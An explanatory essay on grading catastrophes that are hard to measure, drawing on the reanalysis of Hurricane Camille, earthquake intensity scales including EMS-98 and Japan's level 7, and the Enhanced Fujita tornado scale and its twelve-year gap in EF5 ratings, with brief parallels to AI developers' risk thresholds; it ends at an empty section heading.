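# Risk categories for catastrophes that cannot be measured directly

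## Why the worst events are the hardest to grade

A hazard scale sorts dangerous events into a few ranked classes, so that people who did not witness an event, or who have only hours to prepare for it, can tell roughly how bad it is. Seismologists use such scales for earthquakes, meteorologists for hurricanes and tornadoes, nuclear regulators for accidents, and astronomers for asteroids that might strike the Earth. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write them for their own systems. Each class is called a tier, category or level, and a threshold is the stated condition that separates one tier from the next. The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale, for example, has five categories separated by wind speed, and Category 5 begins at sustained winds of 157 mph. Grading is mostly routine in the lower tiers, where events are common and instruments survive them. The worst events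 are harder to grade because they may wreck the instruments, may be too rare for anyone to test a method on them, or may never have happened.

Hurricane Camille came ashore in Mississippi on the night of 17 August 1969. According to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane Camille 1969*, the storm destroyed every wind-recording instrument in the landfall area, so its maximum winds will never be known. Yet Camille is officially rated Category 5, with an official wind speed of 175 mph at landfall.

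Kieper, Landsea and Beven (2016) explain where that number comes from in *A Reanalysis of Hurricane Camille*. They differ slightly from the weather service on the missing gauges, saying the main problem was that hardly any anemometers (wind gauges) stood near the storm's core to begin with. One on an offshore drilling rig failed at about 130 mph. The original landfall figure of 190 mph was based on the last reconnaissance flight, about ten hours before landfall. The crew estimated the wind at about 207 mph from the look of the sea, and dropped an instrument package that reported a surface pressure of 901 millibars. Hurricanes with lower central pressure generally have stronger winds. But the 901 reading did not fit the rest of the flight's data. Three separate calculations put the true pressure near 919 millibars, which implies winds of about 155 mph at that hour.

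The best evidence of Camille's strength at landfall came from Charles Breath, a boat dealer in Bay St. Louis who logged his barometer readings as the storm approached. He read 909 millibars as part of his roof came off, then moved the barometer to another house on his property and read 904. Because he was near the edge of the eye, Kieper and colleagues estimated the central pressure at 900 millibars. They converted that to a wind speed using a statistical relationship from later, better-observed hurricanes, adjusted for Camille's small size and forward speed, and estimated 150 knots, or about 175 mph. The National Hurricane Center's *Re-analysis of 1969's Hurricane Camille Completed* (2014) announced the revision 45 years after the storm and left the category unchanged.

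The new figure is uncertain. The center considers even its present-day estimates accurate only to within about 10 percent, and Kieper and colleagues expect a larger error for storms of Camille's era. An error of 10 percent either way gives a range of roughly 155 to 190 mph, with the old figure at the top and the Category 5 threshold just above the bottom.

### Hazard, size and risk

Hazard and risk have separate meanings in this field, though everyday speech treats them as equivalent. A hazard is a process or activity that may cause harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference, defines disaster risk as the likelihood of loss, injury or damage from a disaster in a given period. Risk therefore depends on what lies in the hazard's path (exposure) and how easily it is harmed (vulnerability). For example, Landsea, in *How does the damage that hurricanes cause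 increase*, estimates that the Great Miami Hurricane of 1926 would have caused over $70 billion in damage in South Florida alone if it had struck in the mid-1990s, more than any other hurricane in the American record when adjusted the same way. The estimate assumes the same storm, so the added damage comes from Miami's growth.

Magnitude is the physical size of an event at its source, such as the energy released. Intensity is its strength at one place, which observers usually judge by its effects there. An earthquake has one magnitude and many intensities because the shaking varies with location, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Earthquakes*. Hurricane specialists use "intensity" to mean the highest sustained wind anywhere in the storm, which is closer to a seismologist's magnitude. In the seismologist's sense, Hurricane Camille had one intensity at the coast and another at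 Columbia, Mississippi, 75 miles inland, where the sustained wind was 120 mph.

A statement of risk combines an event's severity (how much harm it would do) with its likelihood (how probable it is). The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the impact of both a pandemic and a nationwide power cut as catastrophic, so a planner who looked only at severity would treat them alike. However, the government puts the likelihood of the pandemic at 5–25% and describes that of the power cut as low.

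### What ranked levels permit

Most hazard scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale can be relabelled in any way that keeps the order. Categories 1 to 5 could be relabelled 1, 10, 50, 250 and 500, and every storm would keep its place in the ranking. The median storm would also stay the same, but the mean would change, because it depends on the size of the steps, and the ranking doesn't show how large they are.

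Those replacement labels are an index of damage. They come from a table by Landsea and his colleague Roger Pielke, which covers storms that struck the United States between 1925 and 1995. The damage figures are adjusted for inflation and for growth in wealth and population.

| Category | Storms | Median damage (1995 dollars) | Damage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | $33 million | 1 |
| 2 | 29 | $336 million | 10 |
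| 3 | 40 | $1.4 billion | 50 |
| 4 | 10 | $8.2 billion | 250 |
| 5 | 2 | $6.0 billion | 500 |

Suppose one coast suffers a Category 1 and a Category 5 hurricane, and another suffers two Category 3 hurricanes. The average category is 3 on both coasts. The first coast has 501 units of damage on the index, and the second has 100. An official who divided relief money by average category would give both coasts the same amount.

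The bottom row, Category 5, rests on only two storms, as Landsea points out, and their median damage is lower than that of Category 4. It is about 181 times the Category 1 figure, so the index's value of 500 does not come directly from the data. If the index used 181 instead, the first coast would still have about twice the damage of the second, so the average is misleading with either value. But the table provides less evidence for the size of the step to Category 5 than for any other step.

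Physics gives one reason to expect damage to rise steeply from one category to the next. A damage chart from the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2023), assumes that damage rises with roughly the eighth power of wind speed, so doubling the wind multiplies the damage by 2⁸, or 256. Under the same rule, damage can also vary widely within a category. The wind speed figure for Camille was revised from 190 mph to 175 mph, which reduces the potential damage by nearly half, although both speeds are Category 5.

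Stevens allowed averages of ranks a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Some statisticians think even this is too rigid. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that his scheme ignores decades of work in data analysis. They oppose using scale types to decide in advance which statistics are legitimate, but their objection does little to justify averaging hurricane categories, where the first three steps are five- or tenfold jumps.

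The same difficulty affects the risk matrix, a grid with ranked likelihood on one axis and ranked severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that neighbouring bands on each axis typically differ by a factor of ten, so two accidents in the same cell can differ in risk by a factor of 100. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether such grids improve decisions, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is sound advice where the numbers exist, but they often do not for the worst events, which is a large part of why people still use tiers.

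### Why direct measurement fails

Camille presented several of the usual obstacles. Instruments can break, as the anemometer on the rig did, or be missing, as they were on shore. Sometimes nobody can reach the site. No aircraft was inside Camille during the last hours before landfall, when it was strengthening again.

Analysts then use a proxy, something they can observe in place of what they cannot. Central pressure was the proxy for Camille's wind. But proxies can saturate, meaning that past some point they no longer distinguish the worst events from less severe ones. Breath had a second barometer, a decorative one on the wall, whose dial ended at 28 inches of mercury (about 948 millibars). Once the needle dropped past the last mark, the dial could not have distinguished Camille from a stronger storm. The Richter scale has the same problem. According to USGS, it does not adequately separate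 the largest earthquakes, so seismologists adopted a different measure, moment magnitude.

Rarity is a separate obstacle that better equipment does not remove. The National Weather Service counts only four Category 5 hurricane landfalls in the continental United States, too few for most calibration. Aircraft makers have the same problem in an extreme form, because the failures they most need to rule out should be so rare that no affordable programme of test flights would produce one.

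Some events are hard to grade because they have never happened. The British register includes "disease X", a pathogen nobody has yet identified. It gives disease X the same catastrophic rating and 5–25% likelihood as other pandemics, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. With no outbreak to measure, the rating depends on the scenario the assessors chose. AI developers are often in a similar position when they set thresholds for capabilities whose worst consequences have no precedent.

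When there is no usable proxy, estimates have to rely on specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning their judgements into estimates with stated uncertainty. Typically, each specialist separately gives a best guess and a range, and an analyst combines the answers. The panel that approved Camille's new figures only reviewed and commented on an analysis that others had prepared. In an elicitation, each member would have given a wind speed and a range.

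Graders also need a rule for when the evidence leaves two tiers open. They can go by the best estimate, or they can use precautionary assignment, which places an event in a higher tier because the evidence cannot rule that tier out. The two rules give different results for Hurricane Camille on the afternoon before landfall. The revised estimate of its wind speed at that hour is about 155 mph, just short of Category 5, but with the 10 percent margin the wind could have been 170 mph. The storm was then a Category 4 by the best estimate and a Category 5 by the precautionary rule.

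### What a tier is for

The better rule depends on what the tiers are for. People use them to record what happened, warn of what is coming, compare events and trigger action, and a category designed for one of these purposes can work badly for another.

The hurricane scale began as a warning tool. According to NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Camille*, Robert Simpson of the National Hurricane Center struggled during Camille to tell emergency managers what sort of devastation to prepare for. He asked his friend Herbert Saffir to adapt a scale that Saffir had devised for windstorms. The adapted scale came into use in 1971 and appeared in public alerts from 1973, so Camille received its category only afterward.

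A wind category warns of only part of a storm's danger. CNN (2023) lists rain-driven flooding, mudslides and the longer battering from a slow-moving storm among the threats it conveys poorly. Camille killed 256 people in the United States, 113 of them in the Virginia floods, after the storm had weakened to a tropical depression with winds far too low for any hurricane category.

Comparing catastrophes requires finer distinctions than warning people about them does. The center's managers asked for Camille's reanalysis ahead of schedule because they wanted to know which hurricane was the strongest ever to strike the United States. The Labor Day hurricane of 1935, Camille, and Andrew in 1992 were all Category 5, so they could be ranked only by their estimated wind speeds of 185, 175 and 165 mph. Those differences hardly matter to someone deciding whether to leave the coast.

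Graders can also wait for better evidence about a past event, as they did for 45 years with Camille, but they must assign a tier that triggers action before the event happens. Many AI tiers work this way, committing the developer to stronger safeguards once a system reaches them. The boundary can be a capability threshold, which describes what the system can do, or a risk threshold, which describes the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but it requires a probability that may be very hard to estimate.

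Precautionary assignment is appealing for triggers like these, at least where a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution, but it makes an archive inaccurate. If forecasters recorded every storm at the highest category they could not exclude, the archive would list many Category 5 hurricanes that never reached 157 mph, and an engineer who relied on it would overestimate how often such storms strike.

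## Earthquake intensity scales and their highest degrees

Seismologists draw much of their record of earthquakes from damage. To rate an earthquake's intensity, investigators treat people, household objects and buildings as sensors, much as tornado surveyors use damage as a proxy for wind. Every town has these sensors, and historians can find descriptions of how they were affected in letters written long before seismometers existed. However, shaking at the top of an intensity scale destroys these sensors.

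The United States uses the Modified Mercalli scale, which the seismologists Harry Wood and Frank Neumann developed in 1931. USGS's *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* describes its twelve degrees, written in Roman numerals, as an arbitrary ranking of observed effects with no mathematical basis. The lower degrees depend on what people notice, such as waking up or seeing furniture move, and the higher ones on damage to buildings. At VIII, ordinary substantial buildings partly collapse, specially designed ones suffer slight damage, and chimneys fall. Small amounts of sand and mud also come up from the ground at VIII, and well water changes. The abridged scale, reprinted in The Daily Star's *Earthquake severity based on intensity levels*, lists rails "bent greatly" at XI, and "damage total" and objects thrown into the air at XII.

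Many of Wood and Neumann's criteria for intensity X and above have proved poor guides to shaking. According to USGS, they depend more on whether the ground was prone to spectacular failure or how easily the fault could break through to the surface, and the agency says it now gives them less weight. Wald, Goded and colleagues (2024) go further in *Developing and Implementing an International Macroseismic Scale (IMS) for Earthquake Engineering*, saying that USGS no longer uses ground changes at all.

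They also report that USGS seldom assigns even IX. Its staff gave only two IX ratings for the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and the Northridge earthquake of 1994, although the shaking in both was intense. X remains available in principle, but no recent earthquake has received it. This is partly because analysts who set the ground criteria aside have little left by which to recognise the top three degrees, so a recent American earthquake may have shaken hard enough for X without receiving it.

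### Where the damage runs out

The European Macroseismic Scale (EMS-98) helps show why the highest degrees are hard to tell apart, because its definitions specify which buildings fail and how badly. *European Macroseismic Scale 1998* (Grünthal, 1998) sorts buildings into six vulnerability classes, from A (the weakest, such as many adobe houses) to F (the strongest). It grades damage from 1 (hairline cracks) to 5 (total or near-total collapse). For each degree, it states whether few, many or most buildings in a class reach a given grade.

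| Degree | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D | Class E | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIII | many 4, few 5 | many 3, few 4 | many 2, few 3 | few 2 | – | – |
| IX | many 5 | many 4, few 5 | many 3, few 4 | many 2, few 3 | few 2 | – |
| X | most 5 | many 5 | many 4, few 5 | many 3, few 4 | many 2, few 3 | few 2 |
| XI | – | most 5 | most 4, many 5 | many 4, few 5 | many 3, few 4 | many 2, few 3 |
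| XII | all destroyed | all destroyed | nearly all destroyed | most destroyed | most destroyed | most destroyed |

Up to XI, the table follows a regular pattern. Raising the intensity by one degree adds about as much damage as lowering the building strength by one class, so class B buildings at IX suffer similar damage to class A buildings at VIII. Grünthal describes the damage to buildings of one class as a bell curve around an average grade. Stronger shaking moves the curve up toward grade 5, which is collapse. Damage cannot go beyond that grade, so buildings accumulate there, which is saturation in the sense introduced earlier.

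In a village made up entirely of class A houses, most houses would reach damage grade 5 at intensity X, and the definition of XI has no entry for them. A surveyor there could not tell X from XI from the ruins. In a town with some stronger buildings, the surveyor could still tell the two apart, so the highest degree a surveyor can recognise depends partly on the local buildings.

XII also breaks the table's pattern. At XI, many class F buildings have moderate damage and a few have grade 3. If the pattern continued, XII would have many at grade 3 and a few at grade 4, but its definition has most of them destroyed and the effects at the "maximum conceivable". XII therefore works as an upper bound, and Grünthal says that nobody should expect to see it in reality. XI and XII are difficult to distinguish, according to the introduction to the scale, and so are X and XI, according to a later passage.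 In practice, investigators mostly use III to X.

The editors kept the highest degree, which no earthquake reaches, because renumbering would have forced seismologists to reclassify every earlier assessment, and studies of earthquake hazard depend heavily on those assessments. This is a good reason, since an unused degree does little harm. Many practical uses of intensity don't need the top degrees. For example, Wald and colleagues describe disaster loans, available in six Latin American and Caribbean countries, that typically become payable when at least 2 percent of the covered population has experienced intensity VI or higher.

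Even a report of complete ruin does not necessarily mean an intensity of XII. One worked example in EMS-98 is an old French report that the village of Bolène was ruined from top to bottom, with 250 dead. Grünthal cautions that in such accounts "all" more likely means "most", and "collapsed" often means "badly damaged". The houses were probably a mixture of classes A and B, in unknown proportions. The resulting estimate ranges from VIII to X.

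Under the guidelines, investigators also assign the lower of two adjacent degrees when the evidence exceeds its description but falls short of the next. This is the opposite of precautionary assignment, and it suits a scale used mainly to produce a historical record. Where two degrees fit equally well, the investigator writes both, as in "VI–VII".

EMS-98 classifies buildings to address the objection that intensity depends on the building stock, but someone has to recognise the classes. USGS collects most of its intensity data from the public through its online questionnaire, "Did You Feel It?". Wald and colleagues consider the answers reliable up to about VII, which covers more than 95 percent of observations. Higher ratings require someone who can identify a building's structural system and state of damage, and USGS has had no staff dedicated to this since its two specialists retired. American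 analysts have also assigned the higher degrees by expert opinion, without the counts that EMS-98 requires. One of their main indicators of VII and VIII, damage to old masonry chimneys, is becoming rare in the seismically active West because past earthquakes damaged so many chimneys that owners replaced or strengthened them.

Wald and colleagues propose adopting the EMS-98 method, adding the American and New Zealand building types it lacks, and taking the data from safety inspectors. Using inspectors seems sensible because they already visit damaged buildings to decide whether people may enter. Their forms record the type of construction and an estimate of damage, though not to rate intensity.

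### Japan's level 7

Japan once used a simpler rule, later abandoned, under which its top category had no upper limit. Its scale began in 1884 with four levels and had seven, numbered 0 to 6, by 1898, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's history of the scale, *気象庁震度階の変遷と震度階級関連解説表の比較*. In the 1936 version, level 6 covered earthquakes that toppled houses, set off landslides and cracked the ground, and anything worse.

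An earthquake struck the city of Fukui on 28 June 1948 at 5:14 p.m. daylight saving time, when many households and restaurants had fires lit to cook the evening meal. According to the Cabinet Office's *サマータイムと福井地震*, flames spread quickly and left the city a burnt plain. The following year the Meteorological Agency divided level 6 of its intensity scale, moving earthquakes that collapsed 30 percent or more of houses into a new level 7.

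In 1949 the agency also added to level 6 the criterion that many people could not remain standing. It did so because it needed to issue reports quickly, and its staff could judge this from their own experience. An observer could then report a 6 immediately, but because level 7 had no such criterion, nobody could confirm a 7 until surveyors had established how many houses had fallen.

Level 7 then went unused for more than 45 years, until the agency reported which districts had reached it in the earthquake that struck Kobe on 17 January 1995. A rating that depends on a count of fallen houses comes too late to guide the first hours of a rescue.

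The percentage of destroyed houses on a street can depend on the definition used. Engineers may say that a house has collapsed when its roof or an upper floor rests on the ground. Japanese disaster certificates use a broader category, total destruction, which includes houses that have lost at least 70 percent of their floor area or half their value.

Houses had also changed since Fukui. Moroi and Takemura (1999), in *1995年兵庫県南部地震による気象庁震度と住家全壊率の関係*, compared the share of houses that collapsed with the acceleration needed to overturn nearby tombstones. Tombstones are a useful reference because building codes do not make them stronger. Moroi and Takemura found that the average earthquake resistance of houses rose by 40–60 percent between 1948 and 1995, partly because of a national building standard published in 1950. At the same acceleration, as estimated from tombstones, 10 percent of houses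 collapsed in Kobe, compared with 30 percent in Fukui.

A surveyor who applied the 30 percent rule literally in Kobe would thus have rated some districts 6, even though the ground had shaken as hard there as in parts of Fukui that qualified for 7. Moroi and Takemura suggested applying the 30 percent threshold only to less resistant houses, such as those built before 1950. That would keep ratings consistent with Fukui only for a time, because fewer of these houses remain each year.

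In 1996 the Japan Meteorological Agency stopped relying on its staff's sensations and began calculating intensity from the ground motion recorded by instruments. According to its *「震度階級関連解説表」の見直し* (2009), it made this change so that emergency services could respond faster. It also split levels 5 and 6 into lower and upper halves, making ten levels in all. Level 7 now begins at an instrumental reading of 6.5. A new table, in use from 1 October 1996, describes the damage that usually accompanies each level, but the damage no longer determines the level.

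This removed both the delay and the dependence on local houses, but a high level no longer guarantees heavy damage. Two earthquakes in northern Japan in the summer of 2008 did little damage to buildings for their recorded intensity. In the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, the reading at Kurihara reached level 7, although buildings there fared much better than those in Kobe. The agency warns that damage at the same level varies with the buildings and how the ground moves. A prompt figure that sometimes overstates the damage is still more useful for sending out rescuers than a careful count that arrives afterwards.

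The present level 7 has no upper limit. Readings of 6.6 and 7.2 both fall into it, although instruments can tell them apart and the difference is not always visible in the ruins. When the Japan Meteorological Agency was revising its descriptions of damage, it therefore had to decide which level 7 readings to describe. The draft proposed those of about 6.5 to 7.0, the range covered by experience, so the description would fit the mildest cases of level 7.

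### Whether the ground should count

The Environmental Seismic Intensity scale (ESI 2007), by Michetti and colleagues, grades earthquakes by their effects on the landscape. This makes it useful for earthquakes that happened before there were instruments, and for empty country, where neither houses nor instruments are much help. The highest degrees depend on how the fault ruptures the surface and on the area over which the ground shows effects such as landslides and liquefaction, in which shaken wet soil behaves like a fluid. Even after every house in a town has fallen, a longer rupture or a wider area of landslides can distinguish a larger earthquake from a smaller one.

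Its proponents argue that an earthquake hazard assessment should include all of an earthquake's effects, and that considering ground effects may make ratings of historical earthquakes more consistent. People who tested the 1992 draft of EMS-98 had a related complaint, that it played down effects on nature.

Grünthal replies that a hillside has a vulnerability just as a house does, but that investigators have no comparable way to estimate it. Rocks fall from weathered cliffs without an earthquake, while sound rock may need very strong shaking to dislodge it. The water table matters too. Landslides also tend to occur in clusters, which an investigator could mistake for a pattern of intensity. EMS-98 therefore uses ground effects only to support a rating that rests on other evidence. Its editors accept that, as a result, an unpopulated area can at best be given a range of degrees rather than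 a single one.

New Zealand's experience supports their caution. Dowrick and colleagues, who revised that country's version of the Modified Mercalli scale in 2008, noted that rain before an earthquake can greatly increase the number and size of landslides, but they kept landslides as a criterion. Wald and colleagues know of no rating since then that has used landslides, and analysts of the 2011 Christchurch earthquake used only building damage.

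Part of the disagreement is over what an intensity degree should represent. If it should represent shaking, the objection to using ground effects is strong, because wet and dry slopes can fail under quite different motions. ESI 2007 is easier to defend as a record of an earthquake's effects on the land. Even then, the total area of landslides describes the whole earthquake, so a degree that depends on it is closer to magnitude than to intensity at any one place.

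## Tornadoes: estimating wind speed from wreckage

Few tornadoes pass over a wind gauge, so American meteorologists mostly estimate their winds from the damage. Ted Fujita of the University of Chicago introduced a scale for this in 1971. *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak, 2025) explains that he divided the winds between hurricane force and the speed of sound into twelve steps and matched the lower steps to kinds of damage. Engineers at the time could account for tornado damage with winds of 350 mph or less, so Fujita used only the first five steps and added F0 for weaker tornadoes. F5, the top level, ran from 261 to 318 mph and included frame houses tossed off their foundations. Fujita expected from the start that the scale would saturate at F5, because he suspected that nobody could tell the damage from even stronger winds apart from F5 damage.

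Engineers soon argued that Fujita's wind speeds for the highest ratings were too high, because houses fail in weaker winds than he had assumed, especially if they are poorly anchored. In 2002 the National Weather Service rated a tornado at La Plata, Maryland, F4, then raised it to F5. It restored the F4 rating after a structural engineer found serious flaws in all the buildings it had used to justify the F5. Many of the houses had little or nothing holding them to their foundations.

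In 2007, the Weather Service replaced Fujita's scale with the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which Texas Tech University had proposed in *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (2006). The new scale kept the level numbers but changed the wind speeds assigned to them. The table gives both scales as three-second gusts, so its figures for the old scale differ slightly from Fujita's.

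| Level | Fujita scale (mph) | EF scale (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–78 | 65–85 |
| 1 | 79–117 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 118–161 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 162–209 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 210–261 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 262–317 | over 200 |

### Rating a house

A surveyor first identifies what the tornado hit, choosing from 28 "damage indicators", which are types of building, structure and tree. The surveyor then picks the "degree of damage" that best matches the wreckage. A one- or two-family house has ten degrees, from the first visible damage to a bare slab. Each degree has an expected wind speed, which assumes ordinary construction that meets the local building code. It also has a lower bound for weaker houses and an upper bound for stronger ones.

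When a house has lost most of its roof but its walls are standing, it has the sixth degree of damage, with an expected wind of 122 mph, or EF2. The surveyor next checks how the builder fastened the roof. If each joint has two nails where it should have three, or the wood has rotted, a weaker wind could have removed the roof, and the surveyor can lower the estimate to no less than 104 mph, or EF1. Metal hurricane clips suggest a stronger wind, up to 142 mph, or EF3.

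| Damage to the house | Expected wind (mph) | Bounds (mph) | Rating at expected wind | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the roof gone, most walls standing | 122 | 104–142 | EF2 | EF1–EF3 |
| Exterior walls down | 132 | 113–153 | EF2 | EF2–EF3 |
| Most walls down, except around small interior rooms | 152 | 127–178 | EF3 | EF2–EF4 |
| All walls down | 170 | 142–198 | EF4 | EF3–EF4 |
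| Well-built house gone, slab bare | 200 | 165–220 | EF4 | EF3–EF5 |

A house can indicate EF5 only if nothing is left of it and it was stronger than normal. Even then, the estimate cannot exceed 220 mph. Texas Tech University acknowledges that the real wind could have been higher, since there is no further degree of damage.

To rate the whole tornado, the team surveys the path from the air, picks out the indicators that seem to show the strongest winds, and examines them on the ground. The tornado gets the rating of its highest-rated indicator, provided the damage immediately around that indicator was similarly intense. This condition guards against one badly built house inflating the rating, but it makes a high rating harder to support where houses stand far apart.

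The rating depends even more on what the tornado hits. Lyza and colleagues count only 12 indicators whose wind speed ranges extend into EF5. Only four have an expected speed that high: large shopping malls, buildings of 5 to 20 storeys, taller buildings, and institutional buildings such as hospitals. For softwood trees, the worst damage listed is a trunk stripped of bark with only stubs of branches left, which has an upper bound of 153 mph. Under a strict reading, a tornado that crosses only pine forest cannot rate above EF3, and in open country there may be no indicators to rate.

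### Where the wind speeds came from

The Texas Tech team used expert elicitation to estimate the wind speed needed for each degree of damage, because it lacked the money to calculate or simulate the speeds for all 28 indicators. It borrowed the procedure from earthquake hazard studies. The panel had six members: two meteorologists, two engineers, an architect who specialised in roofs, and a consultant trained in both meteorology and engineering. At a day-and-a-half meeting, each member gave an expected speed and two bounds for every degree of damage. They then saw the combined results, discussed them and revised their figures, which changed very little by the third round. The team averaged the final figures without scoring or weighting the experts by their accuracy on other questions.

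Agreement among six people who have seen one another's answers is weak evidence that the answers are right. The figures were probably the best available in 2006, but nobody had checked the figure for a bare slab against winds measured at many destroyed houses.

Users of the old scale also insisted that the new one preserve the historical record, so that an old F3 would remain comparable to a new EF3. The team asked six Weather Service staff to rate every degree of damage on Fujita's scale, then fitted a line through the two sets of speeds:

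EF speed = 0.6246 × Fujita speed + 36.393

F5 began at 262 mph, which converts to 200 mph on the EF scale, and its upper limit of 317 mph converts to 234 mph. The team then rounded the top of each range to a multiple of five, which raised the top of EF4 from 199 to 200 mph and the start of EF5 from 200 to 201 mph. The expected wind for a bare slab is exactly 200 mph, so rounding alone moved it from the bottom of EF5 to the top of EF4. The team also dropped the 234 mph upper limit, partly so that the news media would not always assume the worst case.

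According to Lyza and colleagues, a tornado that swept a well-built house off its foundation rated F5 on the old scale. But all six Weather Service raters put the "total destruction" of a house at F4, although the description they rated did not mention a bare slab. The team developing the new scale added that detail in October 2006, a few months before the scale came into use.

### Twelve years without an EF5

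The Weather Service rated the tornado that struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013 as EF5. The next tornado rated EF5 struck near Enderlin, North Dakota, on 20 June 2025. The gap between them was the longest in a record that the researcher Thomas Grazulis had extended back to 1880 using historical documents.

Before the Enderlin rating, Lyza and colleagues examined how unlikely the gap in EF5 ratings was. At least one tornado was rated F5 or EF5 in 59 of the 134 calendar years from 1880 to 2013, or 44 percent. If each year is independent and has a 56 percent chance of having none, the chance of ten such years in a row is 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Lyza concluded in the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* (2025) that natural causes were highly unlikely to explain the gap.

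The 0.3 percent figure somewhat overstates the case because it is the chance that a decade chosen in advance would be empty, and people asked about this decade because it was empty. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one such gap in 144 years is about one in six. The change in how surveyors assess houses is better evidence.

The one-mile-an-hour shift cannot be the whole explanation, since surveyors rated nine tornadoes EF5 under the new scale between 2007 and 2013. They applied the scale more flexibly in those years. At Hackleburg, Alabama, in 2011, the tornado swept away dozens of homes, but surveyors recorded only one as anchored to its foundation. They also treated vehicles thrown 150 to 200 yards and debris piled in long rows as evidence. At Joplin, Missouri, the same year, an initial survey found EF5 damage to 22 homes. A later engineering study concluded that none of this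 damage required EF5 winds, but other researchers defended the rating because the tornado had moved reinforced concrete parking stops. At Moore, surveyors examined details such as how far the anchor bolts had bent, and found nine homes with EF5 damage. Lyza and colleagues attribute the gap in EF5 ratings that followed mainly to stricter application of the scale.

One test counted every EF4 tornado with an official estimate of 190 to 200 mph as an EF5, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 190 mph. The share of years since 1880 without a top-rated tornado was then 55.6 percent, almost the same as the 56.0 percent before the gap. But one decade has little effect on a 144-year record, and even without this change the share is only 59 percent.

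The comparison by number of tornadoes is more informative. From 1973 until the EF scale replaced the F scale, 0.16 percent of tornadoes rated F1 or higher were F5s. Under the EF scale the figure was 0.10 percent through 2022, and including the reclassified tornadoes would raise it to 0.27 percent. Removing the enormous outbreak of April 2011 lowers that to 0.17 percent, but the earlier period still includes the outbreak of April 1974, which produced several F5s. A threshold of 190 mph might therefore make top ratings more common than they used to be.

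### The rail cars at Enderlin

The Enderlin tornado killed three people. RMU Sentry Media (2025) reported that the first survey rated it EF3, with peak winds of 160 mph. The tornado had destroyed a farmstead and swept the foundation clean, but the buildings were not properly anchored, which limited the rating there.

The tornado had also struck a train. Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) describes 33 derailed cars, including loaded grain hoppers weighing about 286,000 pounds each. An empty tanker car of about 72,000 pounds landed 145 metres from the track. Rail cars are not among the 28 indicators, but their weight and shape are known, so engineers can estimate the wind needed to tip one or throw it a given distance. Researchers at the university had published a method for this in 2024 and found that throwing a large, compact object more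 than 50 metres generally takes EF5 winds.

The National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) estimated the peak wind at more than 210 mph, citing the loaded hoppers as well as the thrown tankers. A fixed weather radar showed the strongest winds where the train derailed, and trees near the river had lost their bark and most of their branches.

This is a strong case for EF5, probably stronger than some of the earlier ones, because it doesn't depend on guessing how well a house was built. Luck also played a large part, since the tornado might still be officially rated EF3 if the train had passed a little earlier.

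### Whether radar should count

Another tornado struck near El Reno, Oklahoma, on 31 May 2013. It was 2.6 miles wide, the largest on record according to the radio station Z94, but it hit few structures. The Weather Service first rated it EF3 from the damage, then raised the rating to EF5 in early June because mobile radar had measured winds far above the EF5 threshold. It returned the rating to EF3 at the end of August because the scale is based on damage, and surveyors had found none above that level.

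By contrast, the Weather Service had rated an earlier El Reno tornado, on 24 May 2011, as EF5 based on damage to an oil rig combined with mobile radar data, although no standard indicator reached EF5. Its guidance now explicitly prohibits using mobile radar in a final rating.

Wurman and colleagues (2021) used truck-mounted radars to map low-level winds in 120 tornadoes. In *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, they report that the radar winds implied ratings 1.2 to 1.5 levels higher, on average, than the damage did. They worked mostly on the Great Plains, where a tornado can travel for miles without hitting a building, so the difference may be smaller in towns. Radar beams also usually pass above roof height, so researchers have to infer the wind nearer the ground.

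Lack of buildings may not be the full explanation, though. In 2024, Lyza and two other colleagues compared damage with data from fixed weather radars. Their results indicate that the EF scale probably underestimates the winds of strong tornadoes, regardless of the type or number of damage indicators they hit. Either lowering the EF5 threshold to 190 mph or raising the speed assigned to a bare slab would produce more EF5s. If the assigned speeds are already too low, raising the slab's speed is the better repair, because lowering the threshold would move the top category further from the winds it is supposed to represent. The National Severe Storms Laboratory has passed the findings on the EF5 gap to a group of engineers and meteorologists revising the scale.

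The best argument for excluding radar measurements from tornado ratings is consistency. Mobile radar teams reach only a small fraction of tornadoes, and none existed for most of the historical record. If ratings used their measurements, a tornado's rating would depend partly on whether a radar truck was nearby, and an apparent increase in violent tornadoes might only reflect more trucks. Damage ratings have their own biases, but surveyors can apply them to nearly every tornado that hits something.

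A record that lists the 2013 El Reno tornado as an EF3 misleads an engineer who wants to know how often winds exceed 200 mph. Texas Tech itself recommended in 2006 that portable radar become part of the rating process, either to measure wind speeds directly or to check the experts' estimates.

The International Fujita scale, which the European Severe Storms Laboratory developed for use across countries, is one compromise. Surveyors still rate tornadoes mostly from damage, allowing for how sturdy each building was, but they can also use suitable wind measurements. This avoids discarding good data, although readers then need to know which kind of evidence each rating is based on. Publishing a damage rating alongside any measured wind speed would continue the old record and still give engineers the better number where one exists.

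### A sixth category for hurricanes

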